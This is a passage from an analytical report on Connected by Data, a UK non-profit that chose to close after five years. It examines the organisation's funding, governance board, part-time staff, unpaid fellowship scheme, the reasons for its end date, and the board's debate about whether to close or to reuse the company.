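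By the September meeting the position had improved. Connected by Data had secure funding for another five months, until the end of February 2026. It expected to spend more than it received that financial year, cover the gap from reserves and still carry a "healthy surplus" into 2026–27. The £23,000 seems too small for that, so the board was probably also counting grant money that the accounts did not yet treat as income. For 2026–27, staff still needed to find £30,000 in grants and £60,000 in commercial work, assuming they ran down the reserves and won the bids they felt fairly confident about. The commercial target was more than two-thirds of all sales in 2024–25.

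Tennison thinks planning from the start to close within five years made it easier to raise money at first. She did not have to keep an institution going, so she could match the team's size to the money available and not pursue funders who wanted something different. This is plausible, but a small team can shrink and grow without announcing a closing date. The Shuttleworth money would also have eased much of the pressure to raise funds for the first two years.

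Connected by Data later lost grants because of its end date. Many funders want to support something that will last, and some turned down projects that staff would have finished before closing, because nobody would be there afterwards to build on them. Some refused even when the team had arranged other ways for the work to continue. Tennison did not say how many grants it lost or what they were worth. In September 2025 the board noted that established organisations with a record of impact often find it easier to raise money. Connected by Data had that record by then, but it was due to close in 18 months.

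## Staff, board and the planned closure

Tennison set up Connected by Data on 5 February 2022 as a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. If such a company fails, each member owes only a small sum agreed in advance, often £1. Such a company can pay its profits to its members, or share out what is left among them when it closes, unless its articles of association (its rulebook) forbid this.

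Connected by Data's articles contain charitable objectives, which limit what the company may do, and an asset lock, which keeps its money and property for those purposes even after it closes. Connected by Data mentioned neither in its first annual report. Both probably date from April 2024, when the board passed a special resolution on the articles, as Macaulay wrote in Connected by Data's *emily weeknotes* (2024). Companies House's *Filing history for CONNECTED BY DATA LTD (13896309)* lists new articles and a statement of the company's objects later that month. The Shuttleworth money had ended in February, so the organisation depended on other funders.

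Some of those funders were American. Under US tax law, a private foundation that gives to a foreign organisation must normally carry out checks beforehand, sign a written agreement and get regular reports on the spending, or pay a tax on the grant. Connected by Data's US Equivalency Determination removes most of this work. The qualified adviser who grants one looks, among other things, for rules that keep the recipient's assets for charitable purposes. The Ford Foundation, which paid for the programme with education unions, is a private foundation.

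Connected by Data also has a badge from the Charities Aid Foundation (CAF), which it says goes to organisations structured and run as non-profits. Neither certificate measures the quality of its work. Connected by Data calls itself a non-profit company, not a registered charity, and it paid about £2,000 in corporation tax in 2024/25.

### The board

The governance board consists of Tennison and four non-executive directors. According to Connected by Data, the board approves budgets, annual plans, policies, and grant and commercial agreements. It also appoints the executive director, reviews her performance and decides her pay.

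Karin Christiansen, the chair, is managing director of the research consultancy Datapraxis and a former general secretary of the Co-operative Party. Louise Crow is chief executive of mySociety, which builds digital tools for democratic participation. Like Tennison, she has a doctorate in AI. Hera Hussain founded Chayn, a non-profit that publishes online resources about gender-based violence.

The fourth, Karien Bezuidenhout, is a director of the Shuttleworth Foundation, the first funder. She joined the board on 17 February 2022, two weeks before Tennison's fellowship began, and the other three joined on 13 March 2023. So for the first year, the company's only director besides Tennison came from the foundation that paid for Tennison's time. A board should be free to disagree with a funder, and this one hardly could have. But the foundation did not stand to profit from the arrangement, Connected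 by Data discloses Bezuidenhout's post on its website, and the funding ended in 2024.

Tennison had also planned an advisory board of seven to nine people, to meet by February 2023. Connected by Data describes the board's role as giving strategic advice, without formal powers, but named no members in its annual reports for 2022–23, 2024–25 or 2025–26.

Connected by Data publishes its governance board's minutes, its yearly plans and its staff's work diaries. Tennison (2025), in *Governance Board Minutes 24 September 2025*, describes the September 2025 meeting as the board's sixth. The full minutes, by Macaulay (2025), in *Governance Board 24 September 2025*, record that directors discussed the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that many campaigners distrust, and asked whether approaching such organisations would damage Connected by Data's reputation. They judged the risk low, partly because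 an organisation about to close could do things that were too risky for others. According to the minutes, staff should explain their reasons, avoid being co-opted and blow the whistle if necessary.

The published minutes show that directors raised no questions about the forecast for 2026–27, although it relied on grants that staff had not yet won. The diaries became less regular as the closure approached, and in the summer of 2026 Macaulay noted that she had not written one for months.

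### Six part-time staff, then four

In its first year, Connected by Data planned to engage two people by September 2022, an advocacy and campaign director and a "more junior researcher". It expected recruitment to be difficult because it had money for only a short period, so it also planned to build a network of freelance associates who could each do a separate piece of work. By its first annual report in 2023, it had a team of six part-time staff on two continents, including Tennison.

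Jonathan Smith took the campaign job. The plan had called for a junior researcher, but Tim Davies, who became research director and later research and practice director, had worked on technology and public participation for about two decades. Adam Cantwell-Corn, a co-founder of the community-owned magazine *The Bristol Cable*, began as an associate and became head of campaigns and policy. Emily Macaulay arrived in April 2023 after nine years at the charity that runs the public libraries in Devon and Torbay, as she recalled in *emily weeknotes* (Macaulay, 2024), and became head of delivery and operations. Helena Hollis was field building lead, a role that involved connecting people who work on the same subject.

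Smith later left. Connected by Data reported that Hollis moved to the Ada Lovelace Institute during 2024–25 as a senior researcher on public participation. That left four core staff in 2025–26: Tennison, Davies, Cantwell-Corn and Macaulay. All worked part time, and their hours varied with funding and workload.

Tennison wanted everyone to be part time so that they could take on other jobs before the organisation closed. In October 2025 Cantwell-Corn started a permanent job, three days a week, as policy lead for technology and AI at the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. Macaulay also manages operations for two other organisations as a freelancer. In the summer of 2026 she found that one of those roles, nominally a day a week, could have filled all her time.

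Cantwell-Corn's move shows how the policy was meant to work, because the TUC was already a partner and his knowledge of AI in the workplace stayed in the union movement. But it also meant that the head of campaigns spent most of the week elsewhere, only weeks after the board had noted that staff lacked the time to keep up their contacts in Parliament.

The team used AI to make up for some of the missing hours. In July 2026 it launched a collection of more than 80 case studies of public participation in AI, with a website and a touchscreen version for its booth in Geneva. Davies wrote in Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026) that the budget and timetable would not have allowed this without a coding agent, an AI system that writes software. He was "slightly less comfortable" crediting the agent than thanking his collaborators.

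The associates did specialised work that did not need a permanent post. Gavin Freeguard advised on policy and led monthly sessions for people who run public engagement in government and elsewhere. Anna Beckett helped run the advisory panel for Public Voices in AI. In the first year, Libby Young collected 25 cases of data problems from the mainstream press and analysed 87 media reports about them. She found that even stories about harm to one person usually involved relationships with others, which fitted Tennison's argument about collective decisions.

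Young then became one of the first four fellows, who received support but no pay. Connected by Data's *Fellowship* offers six to nine months of fortnightly meetings with other fellows, monthly conversations with a staff member, comments on drafts, introductions, publicity and perhaps some subcontracted work. There is no formal selection process. Applicants send Tennison a CV and a page about their project, and the team considers the project's likely impact and feasibility and the diversity of the group.

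The terms are applied loosely. Judith Townend, a media law lecturer, and Kristophina Shilongo, a technology policy researcher, were fellows in 2022–23 and were still among the 13 listed for 2025–26. The later list also includes a physics teacher, a data scientist who studies AI-generated poetry, and Natalie Byrom, formerly the team's client at Justice Lab.

Connected by Data reported that at least two fellows won funding that year through the connection, and Townend said the team helped her win a fellowship elsewhere. Shilongo organised an African offshoot of PAIRS in Kigali for 30 people. But the scheme is unpaid, so it suits people who already have a salary or a university place, as most of the fellows seem to. That is a limitation for an organisation that wants to hear from people with less power.

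### Why it had an end date

Tennison usually tells funders that she chose a fixed term because she knew the problem she had identified in 2021 would not be the problem of 2026. An end date would let the team concentrate on one subject and then make it reconsider everything. A large organisation can run temporary projects around a permanent core, but Connected by Data was too small to do that. Tennison had also noticed that even projects and campaigns are hard to stop.

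The organisation's history fits this only in part. Staff turned from data to AI more than three years before the planned closure, and didn't need a closing date to do so. The point about stopping is more persuasive, because the people who run a project are usually the last to conclude that nobody needs it.

She also wanted to change the team's incentives. Charities compete for grants, so they have reasons to play down one another's work and crowd into whatever subject is attracting money. A team that plans to close has less need to be well known. It can give its materials away, and it needs partners who will continue the work afterwards.

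Connected by Data published its materials and passed on grant money, but it also kept claiming credit for impact, which funders want evidence of even from temporary organisations. Its 2024–25 report presented a Tony Blair Institute paper as evidence of its influence, although the paper did not cite Connected by Data. A year later, it said that another paper from the institute, which also did not cite it, "echoed our arguments".

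Tennison's third concern was how organisations end. Many charities close in a rush after months of hoping for a last-minute grant, and leave colleagues and partners to deal with the consequences. She had worked with organisations as they closed, and knew chief executives who worried constantly about how long they could keep their teams together. She thought the uncertainty did more harm than the ending. A known date would give staff time to find jobs, hand over their work, celebrate and mourn. She drew on Stewarding Loss, a project about closing organisations with care.

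Macaulay found some support for this at the Deceleration Assembly, a gathering in Birmingham of about 100 people dealing with closures and other large changes in civil society. Hardly anyone else there had both a known end date and time to plan for it. Many were angry or grieving over closures they had not chosen, most of them due to money running out.

The last reason was personal, and Tennison called it selfish. She likes starting things and experimenting, and is much less happy doing the same work day after day. She would not have led Connected by Data beyond this stage even if it had continued, because she didn't think she would be good at it. She sees organisations as temporary tools and relationships between people as lasting. She acknowledged that others see it the other way round, and that she was privileged to be able to choose.

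This may explain the fixed term better than the argument she gives to funders. The problem any campaign works on changes over five years, and most campaigns respond with a new strategy or a new director.

### What the end date cost

Tennison accepts that working with others depends on trust and contacts, which take years to develop. She and her colleagues brought many of theirs from earlier jobs, but a longer-lived organisation would have built up more. The organisation also lost some grants because of its end date.

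The Data and AI Civil Society Network was the hardest part to hand over. One of the goals for 2025–26 was to make the network independent of Connected by Data, but by March 2026 few members wanted to lead it or even do the administration. Tennison could not tell whether the monthly meetings were not useful enough or members assumed her team would keep arranging them. She hoped the closure would encourage someone to volunteer.

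The network had shown a few signs of independence. Groups on welfare technology and digital ID had split off from it, and the British Computer Society had arranged an in-person meeting. But Connected by Data concluded in its 2025–26 report that the network needed "active administration and maintenance" to work. If so, the closure may simply leave it without an administrator. Members post in the Signal group several times a day, so it could survive on its own, but the meetings may not.

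Planning for the closure was also harder when money was available. The goals for 2025–26 included archiving all reusable work and making sure everyone had "fulfilling work and jobs in March 2026". That date, a year before the five-year limit, suggests that staff had prepared for an earlier closure. When the finances improved, the archiving slowed.

### The board's debate in September 2025

In September 2025, the board discussed whether Connected by Data should continue after March 2027. It considered what would be lost, what the people involved wanted, and whether the organisation could cover its costs.

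Policy research seemed likely to continue after the closure. The Ada Lovelace Institute and others were doing strong work, and the board was confident that they would take positions Connected by Data agreed with. The board was less sure that organisations wanting to involve the public would still get practical help, though other people had the skills and PAIRS could spread them. The team's work with Peabody tenants might also extend to other housing associations.

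The serious gap was in campaigning. Many organisations supported public involvement and a say for workers, but as one small message among many. Connected by Data had found this message hard to campaign on because the issues were complicated and staff often had to persuade people that public engagement was worthwhile before they could discuss data or AI. Staff planned to spend the remaining time encouraging other organisations to give the message a higher priority.

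This was very close to the gap that had led Tennison to found the organisation, and her board expected the gap to reopen once Connected by Data closed. The technology had changed as she predicted, but a campaign was still needed, which weakens the argument that the organisation should close because the problem would be different.

The board had better reasons to doubt that Connected by Data was the right organisation to fill the gap. The organisation had no funding for the campaign and too few staff to maintain political contacts. Tennison wanted to pursue other interests, and warned that after five years an organisation can start to put its energy into surviving. The board also thought funders could usefully give their money to the TUC, PAIRS or the civil society network instead.

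Directors broadly agreed that Connected by Data would not continue in its current form without Tennison. They had the power to appoint a successor, but the organisation would have been difficult to hand over to someone else because it was so small and Tennison had raised its first money on her own reputation.

The board was more reluctant to lose the company itself, because anyone starting similar work later would have to set one up again. It asked Tennison and her team to consider what problem would exist in 18 months and what would solve it, and to report back in six to twelve months. The board would decide during 2026 what to do with the company. It also suggested that staff write a guide to involving the public, based on their experience since the People's Panel on AI.

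### Three possible regenerations

Tennison announced the closure in March 2026. She wrote that leaders of other campaign groups were often amazed that an organisation could choose to close, while people who worked with the team tended to ask it not to close. She also set out three ways to reuse the company, which she called "regenerations" after the television series *Doctor Who*, whose hero survives by changing into a new body.

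The first was fiscal hosting, in which an established organisation holds the money and signs the contracts for a project that has no legal form of its own. PAIRS was the obvious candidate. The second was for the company to become a loose umbrella for independent consultants who work on public participation and collective governance. The third was a programme to support grassroots groups campaigning about data and AI, if philanthropic funders were interested.

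Tennison was uneasy about these options, which felt "a bit like cheating" after she had argued for a clean end. But they are modest, and the first two would mostly preserve the company's administrative value. Only the grassroots programme comes close to filling the campaigning gap, and it would support other groups' campaigns rather than replace the one that was ending. The earlier programme of that kind had produced few results.

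By July 2026 another project needed a host organisation. Davies was planning a delivery unit for the Citizens' Track, which the team had promoted in Geneva. He wanted hundreds of community assemblies to feed into the next round of UN talks on AI. The project had no dedicated budget, but he was looking at fiscal hosts. He did not say whether a regenerated Connected by Data might be one.

Staff turned their ideas into a single proposal for the board's meeting in September 2026. The outcome is not public. In late November, *Ending Well*, a page Connected by Data set up to document the closure openly, listed only two posts: Tennison's announcement and advice on choosing venues.

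Before the meeting, Macaulay had put off writing a plan for ending well because she did not yet know what the end would be. Tennison had wanted a fixed term to spare staff this kind of uncertainty, but the search for a regeneration had brought some of it back. People had also begun to discuss a third PAIRS in Geneva in June 2027, three months after the five years end.
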